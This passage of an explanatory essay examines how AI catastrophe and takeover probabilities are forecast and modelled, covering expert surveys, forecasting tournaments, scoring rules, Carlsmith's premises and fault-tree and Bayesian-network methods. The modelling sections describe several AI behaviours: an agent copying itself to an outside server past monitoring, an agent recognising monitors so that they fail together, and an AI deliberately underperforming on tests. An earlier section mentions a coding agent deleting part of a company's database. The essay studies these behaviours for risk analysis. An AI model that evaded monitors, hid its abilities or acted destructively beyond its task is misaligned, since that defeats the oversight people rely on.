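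Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The public may give a lower figure partly because it expects AI to progress more slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. The groups' probabilities for the smaller disaster follow the same order, with superforecasters highest and the public lowest, but with only three groups that could be a coincidence. The public sample also consists largely of Americans who had been especially engaged in earlier studies, although the institute weights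 their answers to represent the whole country.

The summary gives only the experts' figures for the catastrophe that kills 10% of people. The other groups' answers might not follow the same order, since a person can think a deadly accident very likely and mass death almost impossible.

AI models now provide a fourth set of forecasts. On 10 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models a similar question about an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times the experts' overall forecast. For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

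The models answered three months later than the experts, after the attack on Hugging Face, so part of the gap could come from news the experts hadn't seen. The models also learnt from human writing about AI risk, so it is doubtful that their forecasts independently support anyone's view.

### The reasons behind the numbers

Experts who thought that power centralization would be hard to prevent often described a loop in which the companies that build AI collect most of its benefits and use them to extend their lead. One noted that ten companies, mainly AI companies, made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, but accepted that this might be a bubble. Another said that pragmatic mitigations would make AI safer without making the market more competitive, and that competition authorities act slowly. A third imagined companies selling personal data to a government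 for surveillance. These reasons are plausible, but they mostly explain why a few firms might become very rich, and explain much less about how those firms, or a government, would escape elections and courts.

On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. An AI with that ability could carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure, and the expert thought developers might not notice its hostile aims in time. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement, to cause a series of smaller harms instead of one disaster.

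Some experts doubted that AI has goals at all. One replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own list of steps. Its user didn't want this, and the same mistake in an aviation authority's records could cause chaos, whatever anyone calls the agent's motive. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "goal" and partly about whether an AI would keep resisting when people tried to stop it. The database example doesn't show whether it would.

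One expert also commented on passive loss of control. They gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, reasoning that cheap safeguards rarely prevent people from gradually becoming dependent on AI.

In LEAP, forecasters who attributed most of the total catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming involved in every other danger, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others replied that the main dangers unrelated to AI are also substantial. The two groups disagree partly about how to classify disasters. If a nuclear war began after generals followed an AI adviser, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a war.

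They also disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The Hugging Face attack, the kind of warning that some forecasters expected to prompt new rules, came in July, too late to influence the answers in either study.

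## How far can those probabilities be trusted?

Researchers must wait decades to check LEAP's forecasts for 2050. The best test so far comes from an older project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, because researchers can now compare some of its short-term forecasts with what happened.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) is the organisers' account of the tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

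According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

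The AI experts and the superforecasters still disagreed at the end about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Four months of discussion had barely moved either group, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the final figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters said 1% or less.

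### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) summarises the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
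|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are closely related, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. The table is therefore better evidence that the superforecasters made one large mistake than that they made four separate ones. Their figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening only if the outcomes were unrelated.

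The experts did better on AI because they expected more progress, but the same optimism made them less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.6 million. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

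But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. That makes them a poor guide to the risk of takeover. For example, a rule that always predicts no coup in a stable democracy will be right almost every year, but it will miss any coup that does happen.

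### Choosing whom to believe

Forecasters' accuracy gives a government little help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions. The most accurate group's estimates of long-run risk were not consistently higher or lower than the least accurate group's, and the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

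Given this result, the superforecasters' general record doesn't support their low figure any more than the AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress support their high one. Someone could correctly predict how quickly AI would learn mathematics and still be wrong about whether it would seize power.

But the result doesn't show that all the estimates are equally good. There were only 38 questions, and the participants' scores were close together, so a real link between accuracy and beliefs about risk would have been hard to detect. Forecasting the next three years may also require different skills from forecasting the next 80. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Beard, Rowe and Fox note that superforecasters in an earlier project did much worse on questions about events more than 12 months ahead. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a test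 over a longer period.

### What the question measures

A precise forecast can still mislead readers if the question doesn't mean what they think. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

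One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The wording avoided the need to define artificial general intelligence, and the answer will be easy to check, but it will depend partly on Bostrom's opinion.

The LEAP question about rapid progress had a similar purpose. It asked respondents to predict the share of the panel's votes each scenario would receive, because the organisers can count votes even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. But titotal's detailed analysis showed that the answers don't reveal what experts believe.

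Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average prediction is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). A colleague who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway, would give nearly the same answer, 25%.

The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP's penalty grows with the square of the error, so the expert's best answer is 26%. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

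The organisers corrected their report, but they can't tell which question each participant thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question. The simplest remedy would be to also ask for the probability directly, even though nobody could score the answer.

A forecasting question may also not specify how people will respond to the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of a large asteroid. If governments were certain to deflect it, the chance of a collision would be almost zero, but the chance would rise again if governments stopped preparing because it was so low. Similarly, a forecaster may give AI takeover a low probability because she expects strict regulation, in which case her estimate is not an argument against regulating.

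### Who counts as an expert?

In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

Suppose every concerned panellist gave a probability of 20% and every sceptic gave 0.12%. A panel of 12 concerned people and 10 sceptics would have a median of 20%. Replacing two of the concerned members with sceptics would lower the median to 0.12%. Few real panels are so sharply divided, but the choice of members can affect the median more than anything the members learn.

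Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the usual choices of whom to ask push estimates up. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them more reason to fear it. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. However, employees of AI companies have a financial reason to think their products are safe, which could bias estimates downward. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside most reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their high estimates and that nobody is using low estimates to support restrictions.

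Knowing a subject well doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. Beard, Rowe and Fox describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They doubted it could ever happen. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what such a disease would have to be like. They then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well, and only one still called it impossible. The specialists had no new data, so their first answers partly reflected how they had approached the question.

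### Why nobody can score very small probabilities

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the **Brier score**, which is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

Suppose Ann gives human extinction from AI this decade a 1% chance, Ben gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Under a scoring rule that squares each forecast's error, so that lower is better, Ann scores 0.0001 and Ben almost exactly zero. On an election, Ann gives the eventual winner a 70% chance and Ben 60%, so Ann scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16. The gap between their election scores is about 700 times the gap between their extinction scores, so Ann has the better overall record even if her extinction estimate was 10,000 times too high.

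Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart by their Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about 100 million. They conclude that exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

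That goes too far, because their calculation assumes that the questions cover every probability from 0 to 1. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Finding 300 unrelated events that resemble an AI takeover would be much harder.

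Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. A forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to aim high. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by giving the average, about 3.4%, although her middle value is 0.1%. But the average isn't really an exaggeration, because a one-in-three chance of facing a 10% risk already amounts to a 3.3% risk. The average is therefore the right figure for a decision about a single event.

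Because the answers will not be known for a long time, the tournament used **reciprocal scoring**, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid policies, this has worked as well as ordinary scoring. For AI risk, however, the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to look up the figures that the last tournament published. Estimates could then converge even if forecasters had learnt nothing new about the risk.

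### Comparing AI with something else

Insurers start from a **reference class**, a set of past cases similar to the one they are forecasting, and count how often the event occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents, choosing a different reasonable class might change the estimate by about 20%.

The estimates differ far more for AI. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects possible reference classes for AI more capable than people. The table gives his weighted averages for a 50-year period, including estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI might control.

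| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Resources controlled by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| Governments and companies | | 20% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | |

An analyst who compares AI with the arrival of human beings gets an extinction estimate more than 1,000 times as high as one who compares it with asteroids. Both comparisons are open to objections. AI can make plans, unlike an asteroid. People also design AI and train it to be helpful, whereas mammoths didn't design or train people. The figure for products measures how often they have serious defects, not the risk of extinction.

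Even within one class, the estimate depends on how the analyst counts inventions. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate must rely partly on a starting assumption. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, the chance that the next invention will cause extinction is 0.5 divided by one more than the number of inventions so far. Freitas-Groff gets about 6.3% (0.5 ÷ 8) by grouping threatening inventions into seven broad categories, and about 0.6% (0.5 ÷ 81) by counting 80 separate inventions.

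*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, explains that counting the people AI has killed so far would help little in estimating the risk of extinction. The result would probably be a very low chance, but it would describe current technology instead of the future systems that people fear.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still better than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His combined estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of resources that AI controls. The second range isn't a probability of takeover, because AI-controlled resources would include a factory that AI ran exactly as its owners wanted.

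Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Analysts have more evidence for estimating the risk of power concentration than of AI takeover, but less than for asteroids. Historians can count coups and failed democracies, but in all those cases the plotters still needed human supporters.

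### Should governments use the numbers?

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, calculating from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. For human extinction caused by AI, they say, there are no similar cases and no reliable theory, and nobody can establish a record of good judgement. They conclude that the probabilities are guesses, and that writing them as numbers makes them look like measurements.

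Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters because governments have to justify restrictions to those who lose out, such as companies that would have to stop releasing their models openly, and a guess that reasonable people can reject isn't a sufficient justification. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for the label.

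Later results count against parts of their essay. They advised anyone who did use the estimates to prefer superforecasters to AI experts, but the 2025 review found the two groups about equally accurate overall and superforecasters less accurate on AI. They also preferred forecasts of AI milestones to forecasts of extinction. Milestones are much easier to check, but tournament participants predicted them badly.

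Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, and that probabilities can complement scenarios. Hickman worked at Metaculus and co-wrote the tournament paper, so she isn't a neutral judge of forecasting. Her argument is strong for predictions about the next few years but weaker for AI takeover, because the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and any particular view of long-run risk.

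A broader reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because any decision about a risk implies a judgement about how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible only if an invasion is very unlikely, and nobody has a reference class for judging that. They also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader objected, if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it.

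This reply shows that governments need some estimate of the probability, though not necessarily an exact one. Suppose a restriction costs $500 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If experts disagreed about this catastrophe as much as the tournament's AI experts did about extinction, some would support the restriction and others would oppose it, so a government couldn't decide from their estimates alone.

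A safeguard that had the same effect for $1 billion would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.01%. Even the sceptics in the follow-up study, who put the chance at 0.12%, would have reason to support it. Wide disagreement about the probability therefore matters much more for expensive restrictions than for cheap safeguards. Officials would also have to guess how much each measure reduced the risk, which may be just as hard.

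Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion, that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They would still rule out the expensive restriction until its supporters could justify a high estimate. Someone who fears AI more could answer that people exposed to a catastrophe haven't agreed to that risk either. This is a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof, which a better forecast wouldn't settle.

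Narayanan and Kapoor have since focused more on what governments should do. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient to failures that alignment doesn't prevent.

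People can support this programme without agreeing on the chance of takeover. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer from both ordinary criminals and rogue AI. Kapoor and colleagues also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research alone, which could give early warning of the rapid self-improvement that many takeover scenarios assume.

But resilience mostly helps people recover, so it is least useful against outcomes they can't recover from. Backup computers wouldn't remove a ruler whose robots had already replaced the army. Reformed institutions could help earlier. For example, a legislature with the right expertise and legal power could stop the purchase of those robots. A government deciding how much to spend on such reforms would still need a rough idea of how likely the danger was.

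## How is a risk broken into steps and calculated?

Analysts can split the path to AI takeover into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. The separate estimates can show where experts disagree, which their overall figures do not. For example, if one expert puts the chance of takeover at 3% and another at 30%, they may expect powerful AI to arrive at different times, or have different views of how hard it is to control.

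### Carlsmith's six premises

The classic example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

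His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
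| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. For the third premise, he expected that removing every tendency to seek power would be very difficult, but thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. For the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale falls far short of control over humanity. But a world that had let AI do that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

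In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the separate premises. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that someone might now put the first premise at 95%, which by itself raises the total to 7.5%. Also raising the third premise from 40% to 60% would bring the total to 11.3%, while lowering it to 20% would bring it to 3.8%. Two people who agree about the pace of AI can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of three because they judge alignment differently.

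When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. He also warned that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

Carlsmith's 5% figure covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. It excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, such as a coup by someone whose AI obeys them.

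### Multiplying average answers

When several experts estimate the same steps, averaging their answers before multiplying can give a different result from multiplying first. Suppose one expert gives each step of a two-step path a 90% chance, for a total of 81%, and another gives each step 10%, for a total of 1%. The average of their totals is 41%. If their answers to each step are averaged first, each step gets 50%, and the total is 25%.

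The survey's figure is lower because averaging the answers for each step before multiplying ignores how each expert's answers are related. The expert who worries about one step also worries about the other, as often happens when people have a general view of how dangerous AI is. The same method can also produce a figure that is too high. If one expert answers 90% and 10%, and the other 10% and 90%, each expert's answers multiply to 9%, but the average answers still multiply to 25%. Multiplying each expert's own answers before averaging avoids both errors.

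### Does a long chain understate the risk?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that number "much too low". The disagreement is partly about the structure of the argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, so all six conditions have to hold, while Soares's is disjunctive, so any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. If three independent routes to disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 27%, but an analyst who considers only one route will report 10%.

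Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise requires. He suggests adding one or two percentage points for such cases, though he calls this adjustment unprincipled.

Long chains may also distort people's judgement. Many people are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so they say 90%. This hardly matters with one step, but ten steps at 99% multiply to about 90%, while ten at 90% multiply to about 35%. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. The fifth premise is about a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, and someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low an answer.

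In the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that refusing to split up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

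If the figures for the steps are right, any route the analyst missed can only raise the total. But that doesn't show how much it would rise, so a critic who argues for a much higher figure has to describe the other routes and estimate their probabilities too.

### Trees of causes and consequences

Engineers can include several routes to a failure in one calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how analysts could apply these and other engineering tools to AI.

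A **fault tree** starts with the event to avoid and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. Suppose the event is an AI agent copying itself to an outside server without anyone noticing. The agent needs a way out, which could be a stolen password (10%) OR a software flaw (20%). If these are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 28%. The monitoring must also fail (25%), so the chance of the whole event is 7%.

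The tree also helps analysts compare safeguards. Halving the chance that monitoring fails would cut the risk to 3.5%, because both routes require monitoring to fail. Fixing every software flaw would cut the risk to 2.5%, because only the password route would remain.

An **event tree** starts with an event and works forwards through what could follow. Suppose the agent has escaped. There is a 70% chance that a cloud company finds and deletes it within a day. If not, there is an 80% chance that it can't pay for its servers and shuts down. If it can pay, there is a 60% chance that the authorities stop it later. The chance that it survives all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 2.4%. Multiplying this by the 7% chance of escape gives about 0.17%, or 1 in 600.

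Touzet and colleagues point to a fault tree that Barrett and Baum published in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. It sets out combinations of events that could lead to the catastrophe but doesn't quantify them.

### When the steps affect one another

Simple trees can badly underestimate a risk if one hidden cause makes several safeguards fail together. A **Bayesian network** is a diagram in which each arrow shows that one event changes the probability of another.

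Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent and each misses 10% of its attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both monitors. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent has learnt to recognise monitoring. If it has, each monitor misses 55% of attacks, and if it hasn't, each misses 5%. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but if the misses are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both miss an attack is now 3.25%, more than three times as high.

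The network also shows how to respond to new evidence. If an investigator discovers that one monitor missed an attack, the estimated chance that the agent can recognise monitoring rises from 10% to 55%, so the investigator should trust the other monitor much less.

Analysts use **Monte Carlo simulation** when they have only a range of probabilities for each step. The computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the overall probability, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose a path has three steps, and the analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. Half of the runs give an overall probability of 0.5% or less, one in eight gives 12.5%, and the average is 2.7%. If the three probabilities are always either all 10% or all 50%, the average rises to 6.3%. The simulation shows how uncertain the result is, but it can't correct poor estimates or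 a wrong assumption about how the steps are connected.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published a method that combines these tools to model AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

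To choose scenarios, the analysts first list possible attackers, targets and types of attack. For cybercrime, this produced 560 combinations. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and looked for cases where AI might help most, which left nine scenarios.

The next step is to build a model of each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each factor by a fifth, the damage more than doubles, to about $104 million. A test of hacking ability alone could miss most of that increase.

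To estimate the chance of success, the analysts divide an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and then gaining administrator privileges. More stages make it easier to see where a defence would help. But too much detail can make the estimate worse, because experts may know how often hackers break into a network without knowing how often each technique works.

The analysts then estimate what the risk would be without AI, using past incidents and statistics. To test their review process, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and asked a cybersecurity expert to review it. He disputed all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the team had warned him that some of the values might be false.

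Fourth, they choose measurements to estimate how much a particular AI system might help. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, because these are cheap and work for many systems. A benchmark stops being useful for this purpose once the best systems can do nearly all of its tasks.

The fifth step turns benchmark results into estimates of risk. For example, the analysts ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. The experts answer in a modified Delphi process that includes a group discussion. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so the nine experts completed only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the team used language models playing experts with different backgrounds.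 In the scenario that both groups estimated, the models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates.

Finally, the analysts combine everything in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they take all the values from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves the connections between that expert's answers, so it avoids the mistake of multiplying averages.

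In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors explained most of the increase in every scenario. In some, AI mainly allowed more attacks, while in others it made each attack more likely to succeed. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Their model predicts that once AI can do nearly all the tasks in a benchmark called BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it, and this prediction may be possible to check.

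Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it could also work for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They make no such claim for slower risks that spread through a series of effects, such as disruption of the job market. Takeover is an extreme event, and they warn that the method probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme events cause most of the damage. They suggest modelling those separately.

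### Bands instead of exact numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a less exact approach. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, probabilistic risk assessment means calculating the chance of an accident from its possible causes. Engineers there usually know what the parts are and how they can fail, but nobody has a comparable list of parts and failures for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

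Wisakanto and colleagues begin with a systematic search for hazards, considering how an AI system's abilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its tools and access could each cause harm. An AI might be dangerous because it is good at designing toxins, for example, or because it is bad at running a power grid. The assessors work forwards from these features to the harms they could cause, and backwards from possible harms to their causes.

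They then assign each harm one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood bands. As Touzet and colleagues describe it, they estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI has the dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

The bands are wide because there is so little data on new and rare events. Reporting a wide band is more honest than reporting a 0.17% chance when the inputs are guesses. Wide bands may also be enough for ranking dangers, since a one-in-ten risk clearly deserves more attention than a one-in-a-million risk.

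But combining the bands produces a much wider one, since three tenfold bands multiply to a thousandfold band. SaferAI's method keeps more information about which values within a band are likely, though the quality of that information depends on the experts who provide it. The three-part formula also suits misuse by criminals better than AI takeover, because an AI with its own goals doesn't need a person to misuse it.

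### What the field hasn't settled

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the main unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Its co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so it is partly an assessment by people who build these models.

Researchers have not agreed on which structure suits which risk. Two teams could model the same risk, one with a fault tree and one with a Bayesian network, and have no easy way to compare their results. Jackson and colleagues think the field should expect to use several models of each risk. If the models' figures differ widely but the same safeguard helps most in all of them, a government can still act on that finding.

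Connections between factors become a bigger problem as a model grows, because five factors have ten possible pairs and ten factors have 45. Most current models treat the factors as unrelated, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Analysts could estimate every connection, but they have little evidence to base the estimates on, and the added guesses may make the result less reliable. This is a good argument for models with few factors, even though they look less impressive.

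Current risk models may cover only part of the danger, since no team can include every scenario. Many participants therefore saw the results as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to deserve action, or help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Researchers can't check a whole risk model against past AI catastrophes, but they can check parts of it. For example, they can give novice hackers access to an AI system in a controlled trial and compare the improvement in their performance with the risk model's prediction. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the result most. These checks can expose a bad risk model, but passing them doesn't prove that the overall risk estimate is right. Using language models as experts adds another difficulty, because the estimates come from the same kind of technology whose risks the analysts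 are trying to measure.

Someone also has to keep each model up to date. Participants thought analysts should revise a model after a major event, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, instead of waiting for a fixed date. Some wanted AI companies to build the basic models and outsiders to challenge them, but Jackson and colleagues warn that an organisation shouldn't audit a company that also pays it for other services.

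The workshop also discussed an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent modelling teams. Such a body could reduce reliance on any one company, but governments and companies with an interest in low estimates would try to influence it.

### Why takeover is hard to model

Analysts can estimate AI's effect on cybercrime by starting from the damage that criminals already do and estimating how much AI adds, but they have no such starting point for loss of control. There is also no accepted list of the steps in a takeover, comparable to the catalogue of hacking techniques that SaferAI used.

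An AI trying to take control might also change its plan when it met a safeguard. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar problem with phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The first 100 attempts may fail, but the criminals learn from them, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed. An analyst who assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the risk. A capable AI could learn in the same way, or wait until it found a route that the analyst had left out.

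The worst problem is that an AI might deliberately do badly in tests. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make the risk estimates too low in every model that relied on the test results. They expect the chance that an AI is hiding its abilities to matter more than any other number in the calculation. It may be more realistic to model early steps that researchers can test, such as escaping from a company's computers, and to treat any figure for the whole path to takeover as a rough judgement.

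### Why power concentration is harder still

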